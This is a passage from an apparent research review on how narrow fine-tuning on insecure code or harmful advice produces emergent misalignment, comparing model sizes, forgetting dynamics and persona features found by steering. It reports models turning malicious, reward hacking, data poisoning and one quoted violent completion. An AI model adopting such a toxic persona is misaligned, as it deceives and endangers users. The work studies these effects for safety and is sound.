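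The evidence suggests that larger models forget less when trained on the same number of tokens, though forgetting keeps growing as training continues. Results conflict when models are compared at equal performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues found that size helped among very small models, while *RL's Razor* found no advantage in the sizes people use. There is no good evidence yet that a 14-billion-parameter model forgets less than a 3-billion-parameter one when both learn the same skill to the same level.

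In studies that varied model size along with either replay or a penalty on changed predictions, a modest amount of replay or a modest penalty usually prevented more forgetting than making the model several times larger. This held whether forgetting was measured by loss or by benchmark scores.

### Suppressed behavior and erased representations

All three measures depend on what a model outputs. A model that no longer produces French might have lost its knowledge of French, or it might have learned not to use it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated these possibilities. (The first author is not the Luo of the 2023 study.)

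They invented a grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They pretrained small language models on the full grammar and then trained them on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models had nothing new to learn in this second stage, so new knowledge could not have competed with old knowledge for storage.

The models quickly stopped producing the deleted rules, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero, but their internal activations hardly changed. They still represented a deleted rule and its permitted synonyms in almost the same way, and when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what came next. These abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

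The learning rate η affected the two processes differently. Each Adam step changes a parameter by about η. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the parameter moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, the steps mostly cancel and it moves about η√t. Covering a given distance therefore takes time proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

Suppression followed the first rule and erasure, the loss of internal representations, followed the second. With a learning rate 10 times lower, suppression should therefore take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. Luo, Lee and colleagues concluded that consistent gradients cause suppression and that random variation between batches causes erasure. To test this, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down outputs the model had already made very unlikely. The probability of those outputs then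 levelled off at a low value, but erasure continued at the same pace.

This may explain why low learning rates preserve old abilities so well. To learn the new behavior equally well, a model has to reach about the same value of ηt at any learning rate. The random movement that damages old abilities is η√t, which equals √η × √(ηt), so at the same ηt, a learning rate 10 times lower makes this movement about 3.2 times smaller.

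A test with ordinary language gave similar results. The researchers pretrained a model on English and French, then trained it only on English. It nearly stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before those representations deteriorated, but relearned it much less easily after that. They replicated the main findings with English and Turkish, which share less structure.

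"Overwriting" is therefore a misleading word for much of what these studies measure, because it suggests that new information replaced old information in the same storage. Suppression leaves the old representations in place, and the slow erasure in these experiments came from noise, not from new knowledge taking up the space. The word better fits the nearly full models that Marek and colleagues trained, which could not predict both languages well at once.

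Loss on old text rises as soon as suppression begins, so neither the 80% figure nor the 3.1 nats proves that a model's knowledge is gone. *A Deafening Silence* also traced much of the forgetting to the model's output layer. During training on Korean, many of the tokens in the old text are rarely or never the correct answer, so training keeps slightly lowering their scores, and Adam enlarges these small, steady changes. Freezing the output parameters with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to such tokens, reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well.

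However, suppression can be hard to undo by editing a model. When the researchers tried to reverse the shift in the output layer after training, they recovered less than 5% of the lost performance, because the model had partly adapted to the shift.

Benchmarks can also count suppressed knowledge as lost. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model trained further on code may answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, and how the answer sometimes appears inside the code. A test that checks for an answer in a fixed format can mark such a response wrong even if the model has retained the fact.

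The spare-capacity account makes a weaker prediction about suppression than about erasure. Extra parameters may protect old representations from random damage, but they do nothing to keep a model writing French when all its new training data is in English. This makes suppression more like a trait shift than a loss of ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues did not test how size affects the two timescales. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found a similar separation between the timescales only in some cases.

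## Comparisons of model sizes after training on harmful data

Studies of forgetting leave open whether a larger model's traits are also harder to change. Several research groups have tested this by training models of different sizes on harmful data. The spare-capacity account predicts that larger models will end up less malicious than smaller ones, while the shared-abstraction account predicts that they will end up at least as malicious.

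Many of the published comparisons show more emergent misalignment in larger models. But few of them vary size alone, and the trend depends heavily on a handful of very large models.

### OpenAI's larger and smaller models

In the supplement to their paper, Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as consistently stronger in larger and more capable models. They trained models on insecure code and found more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, very little in the older GPT-3.5, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. The smaller open models they tested also changed less than OpenAI's large ones.

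OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-4.1 is probably more susceptible than GPT-4o because of how OpenAI trained it, not because of its size. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies how one model can pick up another's traits by training on numbers the other wrote. Among the OpenAI models tested, traits passed between two different models only in the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The paper cites an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that these two started from the same initial parameter values, unlike GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Models that start from the same parameter values normally have the same number of parameters, so if the developer is right, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are probably the same size.

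The smaller versions of GPT-4.1 do allow a comparison of sizes, but the result depends on the data. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained all three versions on 800 false answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then put 320 provocative prompts to each model, generated ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, the average scores were:

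| Training data | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trivia | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Insecure code | about 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The 0.40 follows from the reported average for the three code models. Vaugrante and colleagues set the learning rate for nano 20 times lower relative to its default, so only the full model and mini had comparable training. The full model became more harmful than mini after training on the trivia and less harmful after training on the code.

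They also tried to reverse the change by training the trivia models on correct answers. The full model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the two smaller models still averaged about 0.55. One possible explanation is that the full model's harmful answers depended more on one shared concept, so reversing the change to that concept would correct all of them. Another is that the full model learned more from 800 examples, whether the training introduced the change or reversed it.

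### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes among these comparisons. It tests GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, drawn from four families. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. They used LoRA for the open models, and they repeated nearly every run with a second random seed.

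To test the models, the researchers wrote 240 unfinished sentences on eight topics, including deception, violence and power. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. One of the sentences was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and about tracking the person down and shooting them after it was trained on insecure code.

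Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. This excludes any damage that further training on ordinary code would also have done. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant gap.

| Open model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
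| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | not available |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
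| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also became misaligned, with a gap of 2.38. On the eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues found. Its answers changed a lot when the researchers asked about its wishes or about ruling the world, but only a little when they asked for help with boredom or an annoying husband.

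Across all 13 models, the gap correlated with size at 0.67. The largest models account for most of this correlation. Among the nine models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, the averages from the table correlate with size at only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold near 200 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that the two most affected models, or differences between model families, could have produced the correlation.

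Models of the same size also differed a lot. The average gap was about 1.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and roughly zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It was 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.8 for its base version, which lacks the same chat assistant training. Both differences are larger than the 1.1 difference between Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B.

Comparisons within model families give somewhat better support for an effect of size. Among the Qwen chat models, the average gap rose from 0 at 4 billion parameters to 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. The gap also rose with size in the Llama base and GPT-OSS models. It did not in the Llama chat models, but the larger of these belongs to a later release. Each family contributes only two or three sizes, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

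Schreiber and Goldstein then trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All of them became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the correlation was 0.72. The 0.90 is weaker evidence about the two accounts than the lower 0.67 for code, because many of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, as the medical advice does.

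### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved about eight copies of each open model during training on code. For each of the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, they looked for the last copy that did not differ significantly from its secure counterpart. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

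They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has largely learned the task, so stopping early can prevent it. The 93% is probably somewhat too high, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant, and choosing the latest copy that passes favors later copies.

They describe two patterns of learning. In "Solve-Then-Generalize", the model learns the narrow task first, and the side effect appears as training continues. In "Generalize-First", the side effect develops as the model learns the task, as if the model had learned something general, such as being deceptive, and writing insecure code was one example of it. The patterns were clearest on TruthfulQA. Of the 13 runs in which truthfulness fell significantly, 11 followed the first pattern. In the other two, truthfulness began to fall when the model had learned 6% of the task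 or none of it.

We would expect Generalize-First if narrow training moves a shared abstraction. Solve-Then-Generalize seems to fit the spare-capacity account better, because training first produced a solution with little side effect. But the side effect appeared later despite the available capacity, when there was little left to learn about the task. That timing is hard to explain as a shortage of storage.

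A shared change could also produce this delay. Suppose training shifts a single persona, and this shift raises the log-odds of insecure code and of a malicious answer by the same amount. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose also that insecure code starts at log-odds of −2 and a malicious answer at −7.

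| Rise in log-odds | Chance of insecure code | Chance of a malicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 88% | 5% |
| 7 | 99% | 50% |

After a rise of 4, the model has learned 87% of what it will learn about the task and still looks nearly aligned. Malicious answers become common only later, although the same change has driven both them and the learning of the task from the start. In real training, the last part of the rise would take longer, because the steps would shrink as the model learned the task. So the timing can't show that the model first found a separate, narrow solution. Nadaf's finding that even the first step on insecure code pushes the model slightly toward misaligned answers fits this explanation.

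Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether early stopping prevents the change or only hides it by giving the models hostile instructions, such as telling them to be evil, and counting misaligned answers. Early stopping mostly hid the change in Qwen3-235B. Under three such prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure copy's 21% to 27%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change. When the early-stopped model was told to be evil, 45% of its answers were misaligned, closer to its secure copy's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

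The pattern can vary between seeds of the same model, so model size alone does not determine it. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful almost immediately with one seed, but with the other it learned the whole task before becoming less truthful. In the run where truthfulness fell early, the model learned 98.5% of the task before broader misalignment appeared, so one trait can change as the model learns the task while another changes later.

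Early stopping also worked much less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had achieved an average of 39% of their total reduction in training loss, and every model became misaligned by 90%. More training does not always increase misalignment. When Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code for more than one pass through the data, the probability of the misaligned choice leveled off.

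### Smaller open models and other kinds of data

Any threshold near 200 billion parameters applies only to some kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Each dataset made every model misaligned. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset.

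Misalignment increased only weakly with size in these models, and the Gemma models changed much less than the others. Betley and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emergent misalignment grows with size, but it is at least as good evidence that emergent misalignment also occurs in small models.

Two other studies compared Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues trained them on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the larger model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the smaller one between 0% and 9%. The larger model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to exploit loopholes in how harmless tasks are graded. Betley and colleagues report that the larger Qwen3 model again changed more, but Schreiber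 and Goldstein describe the effect as weak or absent in both models.

Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which covers models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, shows the opposite trend. Schreiber and Goldstein read its results as showing that larger models were less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.63. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and they put the study's power at 49%, so it had about an even chance of detecting a real effect of that size. All the models had low rates of misalignment, so there was little variation for size to explain.

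The most uniform comparison also found no clear relationship. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets with the same learning rate and adapter settings. They tested eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. If the rate of a behavior was r before training and r′ after it, its score was

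(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 0% to 50%. This makes it easier to compare models that start at different levels.

| Model | Parameters | Average score | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 |
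| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Size and average score are almost uncorrelated in this table. Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B, the reverse of what the two earlier studies found, and the two Gemma 3 models were tied. Llama-3.3-70B came second, although Schreiber and Goldstein had not found emergent misalignment in it after insecure code. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its design, since the adapters could change the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues used one random seed. They tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, so they can't rule out an effect that begins at 200 billion.

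The last column averages changes on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Qwen3-32B became more misaligned while its abilities stayed about the same. Gemma-3-4B's traits changed about as much, but it also lost nearly six points of ability. If researchers had measured only abilities, they would have classed Qwen3-32B as a case of successful confinement.

The choice of test questions can also hide an effect. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Some of the small models that other studies count as unaffected may have changed in ways those questions don't detect.

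The steadiest rise with model size within one family comes from a different kind of training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. They added the word "Excellent" to a request, let the model answer, and trained it to give the same answer without the added word, then repeated the process with the updated model. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance with other harmful requests grew steadily with size. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose by about 65 percentage points on each of two tests.

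Compliance with harmful requests is a different trait from malice. The smaller models also started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that an added word changes a larger model's predictions more, so each round of training has a stronger effect on it. If so, a side effect can grow with size even when behaviors share no more than in a smaller model.

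### Other differences between small and large models

Released models of different sizes differ in much more than their number of parameters. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, points out that parameter count alone is an ambiguous measure of capability, since developers usually train larger models on more text. Canale also notes that early studies of broad misalignment did not vary size in a controlled way.

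Some of the parameter counts are also uncertain or hard to compare. The 200 billion figure for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, fewer than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all of its parameters. The total may still be the right number for the spare-capacity account, because unused experts can store information. But it is a less obvious measure of how richly a model represents a concept on any one input.

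Larger models may also learn more from the same training. According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), larger models on average pick up harmful behavior faster from datasets that contain some harmful examples, although larger Gemma 2 models seemed to pick it up more slowly. This result concerns the training task itself, not its spread to other topics, but the two are closely related, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate them by changing the learning-rate schedule. If a large model fits the harmful data more closely in the same number of steps, it can look more susceptible because it has learned more.

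Learning rates make this problem worse. Domingues and colleagues used one rate for every model, which may suit some sizes better than others. Schreiber and Goldstein set a rate for each open model by a rule of thumb, so the rate varied along with the model. When they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its skill at the task, but its gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56, below the average of 0.67 for Qwen3-30B-Base. A change in learning rate can therefore reverse the ranking of a model with an estimated 200 billion parameters and one with 30 billion.

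A fixed adapter rank also gives models of different sizes different amounts of freedom to change. For a square table of weights 4,096 entries wide, a rank-32 adapter adds about 262,000 trainable parameters, or 1.6% of the original number. For one 16,384 entries wide, it adds more parameters, about 1.05 million, but they equal only 0.4% of the original number. Restricting training to an adapter might favor a general change over thousands of specific ones. This restriction is not the only cause of emergent misalignment, because Turner and colleagues also saw misaligned answers up to 36% of the time when they trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They did not repeat that test across the full range of sizes, so the restriction could still affect the trend.

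In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models with higher starting alignment scores lost more during training on insecure code, even after a correction for size. But a higher starting score did not predict a larger gap between the copies trained on insecure and secure code. Any further training may lower well-aligned models' scores more because those scores have further to fall. This could distort studies that compare a model only with its original version, but it probably does not explain the correlation of 0.67, which is based on the gap.

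An answer also has to be coherent to count as malicious, because Betley and colleagues leave out answers that score below 50 out of 100 for coherence. Suppose a small model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them malicious. If half of the malicious answers and a tenth of the others are left out, 50 malicious answers remain out of 860, and the measured rate is 5.8% instead of 10%. A larger model with the same tendency would have a measured rate of 10% if all its answers were coherent enough to count.

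Incoherent answers can seriously complicate these comparisons. After training on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in programming gave incoherent answers 33% of the time and misaligned ones only 6% of the time. In the experiments with harmful advice, coherence and misalignment both rose slightly with model size. In the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 13 in Qwen3-32B, so the judges scored fewer answers from the smaller model, and those answers may have been unrepresentative.

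### Larger models may infer more from the data

Betley and colleagues explain the size trend differently. They think a model infers a malicious intention behind the training data and carries it over to other situations. Working out why someone would silently add security holes to code takes fairly advanced reasoning, which they would not expect from a weak model.

This explanation still requires some representation of malicious intent, but not that larger models share more. Two models might rely equally on a persona for all their behavior. If only the larger one connects insecure code with malice, the same data will push it much harder toward the malicious persona. In the formula from the first section, the gradient for insecure code would have a larger component along the persona direction in the larger model, while the gradients for other behaviors could be the same in both.

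If inference drives the trend, size should matter most when the harm is hard to recognize, and much of the evidence fits this. Training on bad advice misaligned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, insecure code had consistent effects only in very large open models. Qwen3-32B became malicious after training on bad medical advice but not after training on insecure code. In an older Qwen generation, insecure code misaligned the 32-billion-parameter programming model but not the chat model of the same size, presumably because the programming model understood the security holes better.

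Nadaf's results also fit. The 14-billion-parameter model in that study responded almost equally to insecure code and to the same code presented as teaching material, whereas GPT-4o became misaligned only after training on the code without that explanation. The larger model may have responded to an implied intention that had little effect on the smaller one.

The medical results fit less well, because the size trend was strong even though the harm in reckless medical advice should be obvious to a fairly small model. A simpler explanation for the contrast between code and advice is that advice in ordinary language looks much more like the test questions than code does. It may therefore have larger side effects at any model size, whatever the model infers about its author.

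A stronger push on the persona and a persona that affects more behaviors would both lead to more malicious answers, so behavior alone can't distinguish them. The size trend counts against the prediction that trait shifts shrink in larger models, but it is weak evidence that larger models organize more of their behavior around shared concepts.

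## Evidence from inside models that a shared persona moves

Researchers have looked for a malicious persona inside models by comparing the models' activations before and after narrow training. They have found directions in the activations that can turn broad misbehavior on or off, and signs that training on different harmful datasets shifts activations along some of the same directions. But the evidence suggests several overlapping personas rather than one, and hardly any of the studies compare models of different sizes.

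### How to find what narrow training moved

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind OpenAI's discovery of a misaligned persona in GPT-4o. A model represents more concepts than it has activations in any one layer, so a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. The researchers therefore began by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long catalog:

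h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is at one point in a text. Training keeps almost all of the a's at zero, which encourages each feature to stand for something recognizable. This autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from a middle layer of GPT-4o as the model processed pretraining text.

Next, the researchers gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after harmful training and measured each feature's average activity. They ranked the features by how much this average rose across nine models trained on bad advice or insecure code, and kept 1,000 candidates.

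A feature can rise without causing anything. If malicious answers tend to be short, for example, a feature for short answers will rise too. The researchers therefore tested each candidate by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

h → h + αd.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Steering too hard makes a model incoherent, so the researchers used the strongest steering that made at most 10% of answers incoherent. They identified ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened and reduced misalignment in the harmfully trained models when weakened.

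They interpreted the features only after that, by looking at the texts that activated each one most. This order kept them from favoring features whose descriptions sounded sinister.

### The toxic persona

The feature with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, ranked tenth by how much its activity rose. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules) with instructions to play a character. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

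They suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters during pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give such advice.

The toxic persona feature also rose before any misbehavior appeared. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. This fits a single shared change that grows before it shows in the model's answers, as in the earlier log-odds example.

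Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, produce its own answers without being shown any bad ones. An automatic grader then rewarded the wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about a character than thousands of written answers do. The trained models still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that training drew on something o3-mini already represented. Some of them mentioned in their written reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy persona" or were "AntiGPT".

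Training on about 200 benign examples or fewer also reversed the misalignment, even when the examples were not about code. After 35 short training steps on correct health advice, only 0.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. But the model still wrote more insecure code than one realigned with secure code, so the broad misalignment and the narrow skill of writing insecure code are at least partly separable.

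Quick realignment may be partly due to the datasets. In experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few aligned examples erased the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalized the data without changing its meaning, the model went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found no internal measurement that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

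### Helpful-assistant features that weaken

Features that become less active during training can matter as much as those that become more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. Strengthening some of these features realigned the misaligned models. Many of them concerned answering questions or giving practical advice.

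The feature that fell most was also the best at restoring good behavior. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while the other realigning features all made the models less coherent. OpenAI calls this feature the assistant persona, and in chats it was most active where the assistant's reply begins.

Weakening the assistant features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned, whereas strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned and weakening it made misaligned models less so. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. On this view, narrow training strengthens one character and suppresses another. The suppressed character remains available, much as the language model in the earlier forgetting experiments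 stopped writing French long before it lost its representation of French.

### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each harmfully trained model with a copy trained on good advice from the same field, so that features for medical or legal vocabulary would largely cancel out. In all four, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity.

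Researchers chose about 30 features per model by their descriptions and steered the model with each one. Steering with about 20% of these features made an aligned model misaligned. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Steering also reversed misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, where strengthening a feature for the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

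As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. The average best misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features, so disturbing a model by steering is not enough to make it malicious.

Vetter and colleagues also searched for web documents that strongly activate the misalignment features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. Training on these human-written documents produced little coherent misalignment. After another model rewrote them as questions and answers, training on the rewritten version produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. These results may mean that a model already represents villains, and that narrow training links one of them to the assistant's role.

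### Shared structure in activations and weights

If narrow training strengthens an existing persona, that persona should be detectable beforehand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in OLMo-3, an open language model, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions could still steer the finished chat model.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions from different fields overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where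 identical sets score 1 and random sets would score 0.0008.

Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout a harmful training run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because it shows that the persona directions mattered for how the misalignment formed. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. If training could easily have found a confined solution, we might expect the model to learn the bad advice without the persona. The result doesn't prove that the model couldn't do this, because the same alignment scores measured both the bad advice and the broader misalignment, and removing the directions may have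 left the model unable to represent any bad character.

Different weight changes can have similar effects on activations, so whether the weight changes are also shared is a separate question. Nadaf took three published versions of the 14-billion-parameter model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and extracted eight directions common to their weight changes. Preventing a new training run from changing the weights along these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking eight random directions did. However, the misaligned share of its actual answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Blocking the shared directions also made the model much worse at playing a bad character on request, while blocking random directions did not. The shared weight changes therefore seem to involve mechanisms that the model also uses to play characters.

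When Nadaf blocked weight changes along the persona directions found in activations, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. This suggests that training does not necessarily change the weights along the same directions that control behavior in the activations.

There is similar evidence from a much smaller model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three kinds of advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed activations toward misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.001. (Heads just below the layer where the researchers measured misalignment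 may rank highly whatever the data, so chance is a generous comparison.)

Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that a model doesn't have to be large for different harmful datasets to act through shared components.

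How much the persona moves can also depend on which weights are trainable. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, using either LoRA or training of all its weights. LoRA moved the activations toward the misaligned persona and caused broad misalignment, while full training moved them away from it and did not cause broad misalignment. On a second set of prompts, both methods moved the activations away from the persona, and full training moved them further.

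This is some of the better evidence for a version of the spare-capacity account, because the model's size and data stayed the same and only its freedom to change increased. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and training all the weights does not always confine the change. Turner and colleagues trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful advice and still saw broad misalignment.

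### A change of character without a loss of ability

Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that emergent misalignment is a kind of forgetting, in which narrow training erodes a model's safety training and exposes habits from pretraining. They found that questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model also tended to draw more harmful answers after narrow training, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

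Lost safety training can't explain the whole effect, however. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to lose. It was slightly misaligned at the start, scoring 7%, mostly in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o.

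*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 study by Su, Zhou and colleagues, is the clearest attempt to separate character from ability. They had a model play an evil character and answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers. For comparison, they trained copies of both models on answers that were merely wrong.

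The evil-character data caused much more misalignment than the wrong advice did, and the character carried over to fields outside the training data. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed after training on the evil-character data. The wrong advice lowered knowledge scores but caused almost no misalignment. If forgetting caused the malicious behavior, the models that lost more knowledge should have been more malicious, but they were less so.

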